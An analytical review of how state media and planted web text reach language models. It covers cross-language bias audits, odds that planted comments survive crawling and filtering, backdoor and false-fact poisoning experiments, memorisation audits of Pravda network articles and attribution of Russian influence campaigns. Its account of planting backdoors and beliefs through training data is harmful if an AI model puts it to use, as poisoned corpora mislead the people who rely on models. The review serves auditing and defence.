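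The paper's models were obsolete by the time it appeared in May 2026. In *Model Audit*, the team repeated the comparison on nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. This time a panel of six models judged the answers. The team left out questions that a model refused in either language, because a refusal would usually have lost to a real answer and distorted the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in at least one language.

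Comparing a model's answers in two languages measures only the difference between them, so a model with the same strong slant in both would score 50% and appear neutral. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, illustrates this weakness. Judges preferred its Chinese answers about China only 59% of the time, but its English answers were already strongly favourable and described the political system as a "whole-process people's democracy".

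### From China to 37 countries

If press control causes the slant, a similar slant should appear for other countries with a controlled press. The sixth study tested this in 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. This criterion includes Turkmenistan, whose press can dominate what is written in Turkmen, but excludes Spanish-speaking countries, because people in many countries write in Spanish. The team asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system in English and in the national language, then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

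The less free a country's press was, the more answers in its national language favoured the government compared with answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Denmark, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so. The pattern generally disappeared when the team asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it isn't just that some languages produce warmer answers. The pattern also held with other measures of media freedom, but it was weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially with Claude, which tended to avoid judging them.

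*Cross-National Audit*, the team's online update, reports the same behavior in newer models. Loaiza (2025) found something similar in six models' ratings of press freedom itself. The models rated countries with a free press lower than experts did, and restrictive countries higher. The same explanation could account for this, but so could a tendency to avoid extreme scores.

A government doesn't need to control the news to have this kind of influence. Waight and colleagues expect it wherever an institution publishes a lot of consistently worded text in a language in which little else is available. They tested the idea on childhood vaccine schedules, using countries whose schedules differ from the American one. They estimated that GPT-4o, when asked in a country's language, would give that country's official timing 8% of the time if the country had 60% of the language's speakers, and 16.8%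 of the time if it had 98%. The most common answer in any language was the American schedule. American health officials have apparently shaped what models tell parents abroad, presumably without trying to.

### Is Chinese-language text simply more pro-China?

People who write in Chinese may view China more favorably than people who write in English, whatever the government does. If so, a model could learn the difference mostly from ordinary writers rather than from propaganda.

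The questions about other countries rule out one simple version of this objection, that models are more positive about everything in Chinese. On those questions, raters chose the Chinese answer 52.8% of the time, close to chance. This average combines questions where raters tended to prefer the Chinese answer with others where they tended to prefer the English one, and the two groups roughly cancelled out. In the larger audit, several models gave noticeably more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. The models could have absorbed Beijing's foreign policy line or the opinions of ordinary Chinese people, and the control questions can't distinguish these explanations.

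The Llama experiment is more useful here. Scripted news moved the model further than unscripted news, though both came from Chinese newspapers and had similar dates and lengths. This suggests that the effect doesn't come from just any Chinese text about politics. However, the topics were only roughly alike. The categories were as broad as "business and finance" or "local politics", so the scripted articles may have included more about national leaders, for example. The unscripted articles also came from a state-controlled press, so the comparison can show only the added effect of a script, not the effect of ordinary press control on both sets.

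The best evidence for the objection is that random web pages also made the model more favourable. In CulturaX, other Chinese documents outnumber the matched ones by about 60 to 1. Even if each has a much weaker effect than a scripted article, together they might account for much of the gap between Chinese and English answers. The ratio is lower for political subjects, where up to 24% of documents match. But nobody has measured how much of the 75.3% comes from state-coordinated text and how much from other text.

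It might not be possible to separate the two completely. The random pages came from an already censored internet, and the people who wrote them had grown up with the same news. Auditors would need a large body of text by similar people living under a free press, which doesn't exist for mainland China.

The 37-country study helps because it doesn't depend on China. Answers in Norwegian don't favour Norway, as they should if people everywhere wrote more warmly about their own country in their own language. Something that varies with press freedom must be involved. It could be censorship, but countries with a controlled press differ from Norway in other ways, and some of their languages have much less text online. Newspapers that compete for readers may also print more bad news, which would make coverage in free countries harsher.

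Tuning could also explain the gap between English and Chinese answers. Developers may do more of it in English, which could make English answers more careful or more critical than Chinese ones even if the corpus were balanced. The effect is smaller after tuning in Chinese, which suggests that this imbalance in tuning accounts for part of the gap.

Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is conclusive, but argue that state control best explains the results of all six studies together. Their case that a controlled press influences models is persuasive, though the size of that influence in any commercial model is still unknown.

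### Whether anyone intended it

The authors believe that the influence on models so far was probably unintended, and the dates support this. The newspaper articles scripted by the department are from 2012 to 2022, and the newest collection in CulturaX dates from around the start of 2023. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so nearly all of this text was online before there was a popular chatbot to influence.

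In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for the political science site Good Authority, the team says it has no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past. Its studies weren't designed to find such evidence, so the dates are a stronger reason to doubt deliberate influence, though they don't apply to articles scripted since 2023.

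### Languages with little other text

State media is a small part of most corpora, but not in every language. Li and colleagues, who collected the 118 million state-media articles, found that state outlets supplied 17.8% of all Uyghur pages and 7.8% of all Belarusian ones. The figure was 1.0% in Russian and only 0.2% in Chinese, because those languages have so much other text. The Chinese figure is lower than the 1.64% from CulturaX partly because Li and colleagues counted only pages on state outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues also counted wording copied onto other sites.

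Not all of these outlets are propaganda organs. Li and colleagues divided them into controlled and independent outlets using State Media Monitor, a database that rates how much control a government has over each outlet. Controlled outlets produced about 59% of the Uyghur state-media pages and 60% of the Belarusian ones, or roughly 10% of all Uyghur text and 5% of all Belarusian text. State media also makes up a large share of the text in Scottish Gaelic (6.4%) and Māori (6.8%), but all of it comes from independent public broadcasters.

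The 2025 ratings put the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, in the controlled group. Controlled text in Uyghur therefore can't be assumed to reflect Beijing's views.

### A jump that looks like a campaign

In the English crawls, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The share was about 60% until mid-2024, and the rest of the rise took roughly a year, when chatbots were already in wide use. An auditor who saw only these percentages could easily conclude that authoritarian governments had begun flooding the web with text for AI to learn from. Li and colleagues themselves write that English-language state media "increasingly serves to influence AI systems", which sounds like a statement about purpose.

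The percentage of controlled pages rose mainly because the number of independent pages fell several-fold. The number of controlled pages changed comparatively little, so a flood of propaganda doesn't explain the rise. Li and colleagues conclude that independent pages likely fell because publishers opted out of web crawling. The timing fits, since the share of reputable news sites barring AI crawlers rose from 23% to nearly 60% between September 2023 and May 2025.

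State media as a whole was also becoming a smaller part of the web. Multiplying its share of all English pages by the controlled and independent shares gives a rough picture:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | Early 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.6% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.36% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.24% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of English pages fell by about half between early 2017 and 2025. Even so, their share of state media rose from 39% to 93%, mainly because the BBC and similar outlets had almost disappeared from the crawls. The loss of independent coverage may still matter a great deal for what a model learns about a disputed event. But publishers caused that loss by protecting their work, and they had no wish to help state propaganda.

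The 93% figure also depends on how the outlets are classified. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, although government control changes over time. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82% over the same period, which is still a large increase, so using the 2025 ratings didn't create the trend. The choice of ratings does change which countries the controlled pages come from. Under the 2025 ratings, the United States has about 9.2 million controlled English pages in the dataset, more than Russia's 8.3 million, and Qatar's Al Jazeera is also classified as controlled. The 93% therefore includes much more than Russian and Chinese propaganda.

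The controlled share had also risen in 2016, from about 40% to 60%, but this time because the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages stayed level. State outlets may have been publishing more in English for foreign readers, or Common Crawl may have changed which pages it collected. The increase was probably not aimed at chatbots, because ChatGPT was still six years away. If the same increase appeared in a crawl today, its date would no longer be evidence against a deliberate campaign, and an auditor would have to find out which outlets had grown and why.

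## How much planted text gets from the web into a trained model

To influence a model, planted text has to get through the same crawling, extraction and filtering as every other page, and then change the model's answers despite everything else the corpus contains on the subject. An auditor can look for evidence at each step, such as a page that Common Crawl saved without its text or a planted passage in an open corpus.

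### The odds for a web comment

Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments posted on other people's websites. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the chances of passing each stage:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filters)

They scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 release of Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid posting anything on real sites, they replaced existing comments in the saved pages with test passages averaging 37.5 words. The extraction software kept 71.9% of these. Of the remaining pages, 28.8% passed the simple rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter, which comes to about 5.5% for the three filters together. The full estimate is therefore

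0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the figures for each stage multiply to 0.13%.

The 0.13% figure is the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the corpus. A campaign would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in. It would leave similar comments across a huge number of unrelated sites, and an auditor could search a crawl for them. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. However, this assumes that an attacker tries every page in the crawl, and it compares a share of crawled pages with a share of the finished corpus.

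Real attackers would probably get less text through than the paper estimates. The 3.4% includes sites that require an account, and in the paper's breakdown only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without one. If only those pages count, the estimate falls to about 0.03%, and that doesn't account for comments removed by moderators or spam filters. The filters used to select training data add little protection. Pages with their original comments survived 7.2% of the time, and the team found no significant difference when it replaced those comments with planted ones. These filters evaluate the whole page, so a planted comment usually passes or fails with the article above it.

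These odds don't apply to a campaign that runs its own websites. It doesn't have to post in other sites' comment sections, but its text doesn't appear alongside a respectable article, and developers can block its domains. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that its developers removed sites on public blocklists, including one kept by Latvia's media regulator, and still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text. They then sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted those about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues, which removed about 5% of the documents. A filter that broad would also delete independent reporting on the same subjects.

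Blocklists miss a lot of propaganda because it spreads beyond the sites that specialise in it. For *SWARM* (2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the marked pages, many of which were on mainstream sites. Language models that read the content did better, but the best scored only 0.73 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms.

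### Adverts and rewritten text

Automated advertising can put text on thousands of other people's pages, but that text doesn't seem to reach archived copies of them. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no advertising text. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because a script fills them only when a browser opens the page.

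The team then opened 10,000 of the pages in a browser that runs scripts. Most of the slots filled, but about three-quarters held their adverts in a separate frame, which the browser keeps apart from the page's own text. The few slots with readable text contained Google's automatic topic links or stray code. The study left out sponsored articles, which publishers print as part of the page and crawlers can read normally.

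Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how well several kinds of planted text survive this rewriting. Plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but strings of random characters survived in only 1.2%. Artificial trigger phrases, which laboratory attacks often use, survived in 6.7%. An ordinary-sounding political claim would probably survive better than most text that security researchers use in experiments.

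### What small models kept after tuning

To see whether planted text in a corpus has any effect, Graf and colleagues used the company-preference test, in which a model chooses between two sentences with the company names swapped. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Without planted text, the models chose the promoted company slightly more than half the time. The table shows how much that share rose, in percentage points, when planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

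| Model size (parameters) | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the planted text had about the same effect in models of every size. Tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples removed much of the effect, and more of it in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. These results are for planted text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. When the planted text was plain prose, the largest model showed no shift after tuning.

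The team also tried much smaller amounts. At 0.001% of tokens, the largest model still shifted by 11 points before tuning and by about 2 afterwards. The model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is still 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 passages of 50 tokens each, all copies of 40 originals.

The gap between Chinese and English answers about China survives tuning in every commercial model that Waight and colleagues tested. Commercial models are far larger than the models discussed above, so one might expect tuning to erase planted preferences from them almost entirely. But the state's wording was much more common in the China case, and it covered many subjects in many phrasings. The company test also used only 20 pairs of sentences for each pair of companies, so differences of two or three points may be noise.

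### Why 250 documents can plant a backdoor but not necessarily a belief

The most quoted figure in discussions of planted text, 250 documents, comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues' *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. The attack didn't work with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

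Each planted document began with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, but didn't make any claims. The models learned to write gibberish after the trigger phrase and otherwise behaved normally. Security researchers call this a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen cue. In a smaller experiment, the cue made a model switch from English to German.

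A political belief should be harder to plant than a backdoor. The trigger phrase presumably appeared nowhere else in the corpus, so nothing contradicted the 250 documents. A corpus contains a vast number of documents about the war in Ukraine, and many contradict any given account of it. A planted belief also has to appear in answers to ordinary questions, whereas a backdoor affects only people who type the trigger phrase.

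Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic tuning. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. They leave open whether more complex behaviour would need more documents. DFRLab cites the study as showing that 250 documents can compromise the answers of even very large models. That is true of answers to prompts containing the trigger, but the study doesn't show that 250 articles would change what a model writes about Ukraine.

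The result may be more relevant to data voids. An invented scandal about an obscure official resembles a trigger phrase in that the corpus contains nothing else about it. A few hundred articles might be enough to plant such a scandal in a model, but Souly and colleagues didn't test factual claims.

### How many documents change a belief

Researchers who implant false facts have usually needed thousands of documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chatbot, on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents that treated a false claim as true. The model's answers typically began to follow the claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, needed more. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used 10,000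 documents for each fact they implanted separately in a smaller model.

Implanting a fact was easier in these experiments than it would be through the web. The researchers added the false documents at the end of training and didn't mix in text that contradicted them. In pretraining, the same documents would be scattered among trillions of tokens, so a campaign might need many more. However, Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and found little difference in how well the model learned the claim, so a campaign may not need reputable outlets.

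The balance between false and true statements also matters. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, gave models of up to 7 billion parameters further training on statements about 52 subjects, such as the capital of France, and varied the share that was false:

| False statements in the training text | Answers that followed the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
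| 90–100% | more than 55% |

Even when half the statements were false, the models gave the false answer in only about three cases out of ten, presumably because their earlier training had taught them the true one. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) found a weaker preference for the truth in models with no earlier training. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a corrupted one, and a model with 86 million parameters favoured the correct version 59.0% of the time. The paper suggests that this protection could fail when the errors are consistent with one another. If so, models would be worse at resisting propaganda than random mistakes, because a campaign repeats the same false story.

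A small number of passages can affect a model if they make up enough of its training text. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages from misleading Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, mixed into 256,000 tokens of text. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson, but 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

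The team then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. Models trained on the false posts said in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. The three training runs on the false posts gave 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The posts made up 1.76% of the training text, a far higher share than a small campaign could expect to reach in a web corpus.

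Some of the models retained the story of arson arrests without the inflated number. A memorisation test could therefore miss the influence of these posts, because a model can learn a story without being able to reproduce it word for word.

Tian and Rizoiu also found that the apparent size of a change depends on how an auditor measures it. They trained eight models on 1,000 statements of a false capital, such as Berlin for France. When the models chose directly between the true and false capitals, they favoured the false one at least 95.8% of the time. But in a game where the capital was inferred from a model's yes-or-no answers, the false capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Many of these false capitals are therefore not model beliefs.

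*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the political positions in training data with those that models expressed on eight policy issues, and found a correlation of 0.88. This suggests that a model's political leaning follows the overall balance of opinion in its training data. But the study covered only eight issues, and a correlation can't establish cause.

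None of these experiments shows how many articles it would take to change a commercial model's account of a war. An auditor should compare the planted text with everything else in the corpus on the same subject, because a count of documents alone could be misleading.

### What DFRLab found in Common Crawl

In November 2024, Common Crawl held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site. A year later it held about 40,000. DFRLab thinks the number rose because the crawler assigned the site a higher value. The site's own list of pages was growing much faster than Common Crawl's, so Common Crawl was collecting only some of what the site published.

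If all 40,000 articles were in a single release of about 2 billion pages, they would make up

40,000 / 2,000,000,000 = 0.00002

or 0.002% of it. The true share is probably lower, since the 40,000 built up over several releases. Openly state-run Russian outlets have a much larger presence. The English pages that Li and colleagues found from them in FineWeb outnumber the Pravda articles by about 200 to 1, although FineWeb covers twelve years of crawls and has already been through filters.

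DFRLab writes that such a concentration of propaganda will "almost certainly skew" future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The page count doesn't justify that much confidence. The Pravda articles would be a tiny fraction of English text about the war, but they might be most of the text about an incident that few others covered. DFRLab expects larger effects in languages with less text, which is plausible, but the 40,000 figure covers only English. To test either possibility, an auditor would need to know how many articles survive filtering and how much other text covers the same subject.

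The table compares what Common Crawl held with what Llama 3.1 405B Base reproduced in DFRLab's memorisation tests.

| Material | What Common Crawl held | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network, English site | 37 articles, rising to about 40,000 in a year | Almost all published too late to test |
| RT article on Ukrainian laboratories | At least 17 copies from 2023 | The article, nearly word for word |
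| RRN, a Doppelgänger site | Nearly 10,000 pages | Nothing in DFRLab's tests |
| Glassbridge news pages | Pages without the article text | Nothing in DFRLab's tests |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | A CGTN release nearly word for word, plus some firms' phone numbers and addresses |

The difference between RT and RRN may come from repetition. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens after inserting known passages between 1 and 256 times. The models memorised a passage better when its copies made up a larger share of the corpus. They could also forget passages that appeared only early in training. Common Crawl had many copies of the one RT article, but RRN's pages may have included few copies of any one article. Meta's filters may also have removed RRN, and DFRLab's test can't distinguish between these explanations.

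DFRLab also reports individual successes and failures rather than a success rate, and it doesn't say how often the model could complete equally widespread ordinary news articles. Waight and colleagues made that kind of comparison in their tests of Chinese phrases. Without such a comparison, DFRLab's results show that some state propaganda reached the model, but not that the model memorised it more readily than other news.

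Testing the Pravda articles would require a base model with training data from after 2023, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the audit on such a model. An easier first step would be to search an open corpus such as FineWeb, whose English part includes crawls up to mid-2025. An auditor could look for the network's web addresses there and count the articles that passed FineWeb's filters, which would show whether the articles can get into a filtered corpus.

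Searching Common Crawl for Pravda documents requires an accurate list of addresses, because "pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages. Brandizzi's blog post *The Digital Poisoners* reports nearly 2 million Pravda documents for 2024 alone. The search first matched any address containing "pravda" and later used a list of 306 domains. But the counts go back to 2013, and about two-thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak. Slovakia has a national newspaper called *Pravda*, and *Ukrainska Pravda* is one of Ukraine's best-known news sites, so the total probably includes much ordinary journalism.

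Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda. The search also covered Nemotron, a filtered corpus from the chip company Nvidia, and found 30 matches per million documents in its high-quality part and 2 per million in its low-quality part. One would expect that difference if the matches were mostly real newspapers rather than spam.

### Tracing an answer back to its training text

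An auditor may want to trace a suspicious answer to the documents behind it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does part of this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data are public. The tool looks up phrases in an index of the training data, so it doesn't have to read all 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds the longest passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds.

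The same method would work on any model, but it requires the complete training data, so outsiders can't use it to audit most commercial chatbots. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a match as a cause. A model may have learned a claim from a document that words it differently, while the matching document had little effect.

Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code and found that renaming variables broke longer passages into short, common fragments, so the true source no longer ranked first in the results. Rewording or translating a propaganda article would probably have the same effect.

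Searching by meaning could find a paraphrase that OLMoTrace would miss. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that represents an answer and each piece of training text as lists of numbers, then retrieves the text whose numbers are closest to the answer's. This search could also return documents that merely discuss the same subject. Influence functions, an older statistical method, are meant to estimate how an answer would change if a particular document had been left out of training. Both papers describe them as requiring too much computation for models of this size.

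The cleanest test is still to train models with and without the suspect text, as Wei and colleagues did with models of up to 8 billion parameters. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding documents about a particular fact usually taught a model the fact and removing them usually kept it from learning the fact, but neither always worked. If a model still repeated a false claim after its developer had removed every Pravda article, it might have learned the claim from RT, or from a newspaper that quoted it.

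## How investigators establish that a state is behind a campaign

Even if an auditor traces a chatbot's answer to a website, the site's owner may be hidden, and any link to a government may be informal. Attribution is a reasoned judgement about who is responsible for a campaign, stated with a level of confidence. Investigators rarely have a contract or a confession, so they usually combine many smaller pieces of evidence.

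In 2022, James Pamment and Victoria Smith published a method for establishing whether a state is behind a campaign, written for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga and a sister centre in Helsinki. The method sorts evidence into three types: technical, behavioural and contextual. In *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (2026), Smith, Pamment and colleagues tested it on Russian campaigns about Ukraine.

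### Three kinds of evidence

Technical evidence includes domain registrations, server addresses and shared code. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, looked for new sites carrying the same material. They counted a site as RT's only if it matched RT on at least two technical points, such as a server address and a Google Analytics code, which site owners use to measure traffic. Two sites with the same code send traffic data to the same account, so the same people probably control both.

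A clue is stronger the rarer it is among innocent sites. Its strength can be written as a ratio:

P(clue | the claim is true) / P(clue | the claim is false)

A shared Analytics code is strong evidence that two sites have the same operator, because strangers have little reason to use each other's accounts. Smith and colleagues also examine fondfbr.ru, the site of a sham human-rights foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. They list its Russian registrar, a server it shares with about 1,700 other sites, and its free security certificates. Each of these clues is almost no evidence, since countless ordinary sites have them too. The team accepts that none proves anything alone, but argues that together they raise confidence. They would do so only if they were independent, and all three could come with one cheap hosting package. The foundation's known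 tie to Prigozhin is much better evidence.

Behavioural evidence concerns how text spreads, including when sites post and which sources they copy. In one case, at least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets ran a false story about Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers attacking each other. Some credited the state news agency RIA Novosti, which credited a propagandist's Telegram channel. But TASS, another state agency, had published the story before it appeared on that channel, so the Telegram post can't have been TASS's source, and the story probably reached both by another route. Three other outlets published the same text and picture at the same time. This is weaker evidence, because newspapers that share an owner or a wire service often do the same.

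Contextual evidence covers the message, its timing and who benefits from it. In September 2023 a woman posing as a former Cartier intern alleged in a video that Ukraine's first lady had spent $1.1 million at the shop. The video appeared first on a private Instagram account, then on a YouTube account with no earlier activity, and then spread through websites and Telegram channels. An Italian news site found that the woman was a student from St Petersburg. The story fitted a common Russian claim that Ukraine's leaders waste Western aid. But a volunteer who sincerely believes this would publish similar claims at similar moments, so contextual evidence can suggest who is responsible but can't establish a link to a state.

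### From evidence to a stated confidence

Most investigators cannot get some of the best evidence. Payment records can tie a campaign directly to whoever funds it, but the companies that hold them usually release them only to the police. Platforms keep their account data private, and governments classify their intelligence.

Throughout an investigation, investigators must also consider whether naming someone is lawful and proportionate. A public accusation can expose an intelligence source, provoke a lawsuit, or harm a private citizen who was only expressing an opinion. Anne-Sophie Dhiver, VIGINUM's deputy head, says in The Record's *Focus on Elon Musk’s algorithms, not his words, says France’s disinformation agency* that going public is "always a political decision". A government's silence about a campaign is therefore poor evidence that no state was involved.

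A published attribution should state a confidence level and define it. On a 100-point scale, "high" confidence means 80 or more in STIX, a format for exchanging data about threats, but 60 to 79 in a framework from the research project ADAC.io. Smith and colleagues recommend giving a range, the types of evidence behind it, and the main gaps. For high confidence, they want independent evidence of at least two types.

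Their main example doesn't fully meet this standard. It draws on more than 130,000 posts about corruption in Ukraine from the second half of 2023. In a sample of incidents, Telegram channels reposted the same text within one to three minutes. The team concluded with high confidence, meaning at least 80%, that the Russian state had shaped or coordinated the campaign. Part of its evidence was that the messages matched Russian propaganda. But analysts had already used that match to decide which incidents were pro-Kremlin, so it isn't independent evidence of who was behind them. The synchronised posting is independent of that decision, but it shows only that somebody coordinated the channels, and the team had no contracts or payment records.

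### Degrees of state responsibility

Jason Healey devised a ten-stage "spectrum of state responsibility" for cyberattacks, and Smith and colleagues adapted it to influence campaigns. In the first two stages, the government tries to stop the campaign, whether or not it has the laws and skills to succeed. The table shows the other eight.

| Stage | What the government does | Evidence an investigator would look for |
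|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Knows about the campaign and takes no action | Signs that officials knew |
| Encouraged | Encourages it as policy, while others control it | Officials who repeat or endorse its claims |
| Shaped | Gives some support, while others control it | Informal contact with officials; claims that change when the official line does |
| Coordinated | Coordinates outside groups and helps them, often secretly | Contracts, shared information or technical help |
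| Ordered | Has outsiders run the campaign on its behalf | Proof of command, and of substantial support |
| Rogue-conducted | Has officials who run it without approval | Internal records showing that nobody authorised it |
| Executed or integrated | Runs it with its own staff and resources | Proof of direct government control |

Contractors can fall almost anywhere on this scale. A web firm's campaign belongs at "ordered" if the firm runs it on a ministry's instructions, and at "ignored" if a private businessman pays for it and officials knowingly let it happen. Volunteers who post without prompting usually belong at "ignored" or "encouraged", but they can be hard to place. In the corruption campaign, 11 accounts posted 19 near-identical comments that matched templates from a Telegram channel called Digital Army of Russia. Even if every commenter was a volunteer, an investigator would have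 to know who ran the channel to place them on the scale.

The lower stages, such as encouragement and informal support, wouldn't normally meet the International Law Commission's test of instructions, direction or control. A campaign can therefore be "state-shaped" without legally being an act of the state.

### VIGINUM's four criteria

In its activity report for 2024, VIGINUM (2025) lists four criteria for what French officials call foreign digital interference:

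- The campaign could harm France's fundamental interests.
- Its content is plainly inaccurate or misleading.
- Someone spreads it, or intends to, by artificial or automated means, deliberately and on a large scale.
- A foreign state or a foreign non-state body is involved, directly or indirectly.

These criteria apply regardless of the intended reader. The word "deliberately" refers to spreading the content, not to influencing a person or a model, so a campaign written for French voters and one written only for crawlers could both qualify. The criteria also don't require a state, since a foreign company is enough. "We are not the Ministry of Truth," Dhiver told The Record, explaining that the agency cares much more about how content is distributed than about what it says.

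### The Portal Kombat case

VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) began with one website, pravda-fr.com. Investigators found four sites aimed at other countries that shared its server address in Russia, HTML structure, design and outgoing links. Four of the five domains had been registered on the same day. Together, these matches are strong evidence of a single operator.

The investigators then found 41 sites aimed at Russian speakers in Ukraine, which had the same browser icon as the Pravda sites and very similar server addresses. To find where pravda-fr.com was really hosted, VIGINUM requested it from each of 255 addresses in the same range until one responded. VIGINUM concluded with high confidence that the two groups of sites shared infrastructure. Another 147 sites, the oldest from 2013, brought the total to 193.

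The five Pravda sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months, all copied from Telegram channels, official websites and Russian news agencies such as TASS. Machine translation rendered the name of Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, as "The Column". These details suggest automation and a Russian-speaking operator, but they don't show that the news agencies were involved, because anyone can copy their articles.

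In part two, VIGINUM identified a company called TigerWeb, a web developer in Russian-occupied Crimea. Archived copies of some of the older sites had TigerWeb's logo next to the words "development and technical support", and still older copies gave an email address for its head, Yevgeny Shevchenko. TigerWeb's website also had a page for lugansk-news.ru, one of the 41 sites for Ukraine. The logo and email address link TigerWeb to the older sites, but its link to the Pravda sites depends on the shared infrastructure.

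The evidence for a link to the Russian state is much weaker. In 2015 and 2016 Shevchenko was a project manager at Krymtechnologii, a company under Crimea's Russian-backed information ministry. In 2020 he came second in the regional round of a web-development competition, and the minister presented the prizes. These facts show that he had contact with the authorities, but a developer in a small region could easily have worked for its government and still run a separate business.

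VIGINUM also noticed similarities to Inforos, a network of websites that the United States attributes to the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Both networks, for example, created few sites between the end of 2013 and late 2018. VIGINUM couldn't confirm a direct link and suggested that TigerWeb might be working for an operator "whose identity is not known at this stage".

A year later, DFRLab's *Russia's so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide*, an investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, confirmed TigerWeb's role. The team found the TigerWeb logo on archived pages of crimea-news.com, which VIGINUM had also used, and of sochi-news.com. One new finding was that TigerWeb's website and 14 news sites shared a Google AdSense code, which identifies an advertising account. Another was that the older sites and the Pravda sites fetched their articles through an identical internal interface,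 which strengthens the weakest part of VIGINUM's chain of evidence.

DFRLab also found a review, apparently from a client at crimea-news.com, praising TigerWeb for building "a news aggregator of Crimea". If genuine, it confirms that TigerWeb built the site and suggests that somebody else ordered it. But both investigations found that Shevchenko had been running Crimean news sites before the firm formally existed, so he or a colleague could have written the review as advertising. Given the AdSense code, the older sites may also have begun as a business. Either way, the review doesn't mention a government. DFRLab found that TigerWeb had built a website for a property valuer that Russian occupation authorities later hired, but this too is only an indirect link to the state.

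The EU sanctioned Shevchenko and TigerWeb on 15 July 2025. In *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1443* (2025), the Council of the European Union stated that TigerWeb runs Portal Kombat and that Shevchenko is "responsible for, implementing and supporting" actions attributable to the Russian government. In its reasons for sanctioning them, the Council didn't mention an order, a payment or a contract. In the same decision, it gave much more direct grounds for sanctioning Aleksey Shavrov, a GRU officer: he had instructed an associate to place articles in European media and had paid for their publication.

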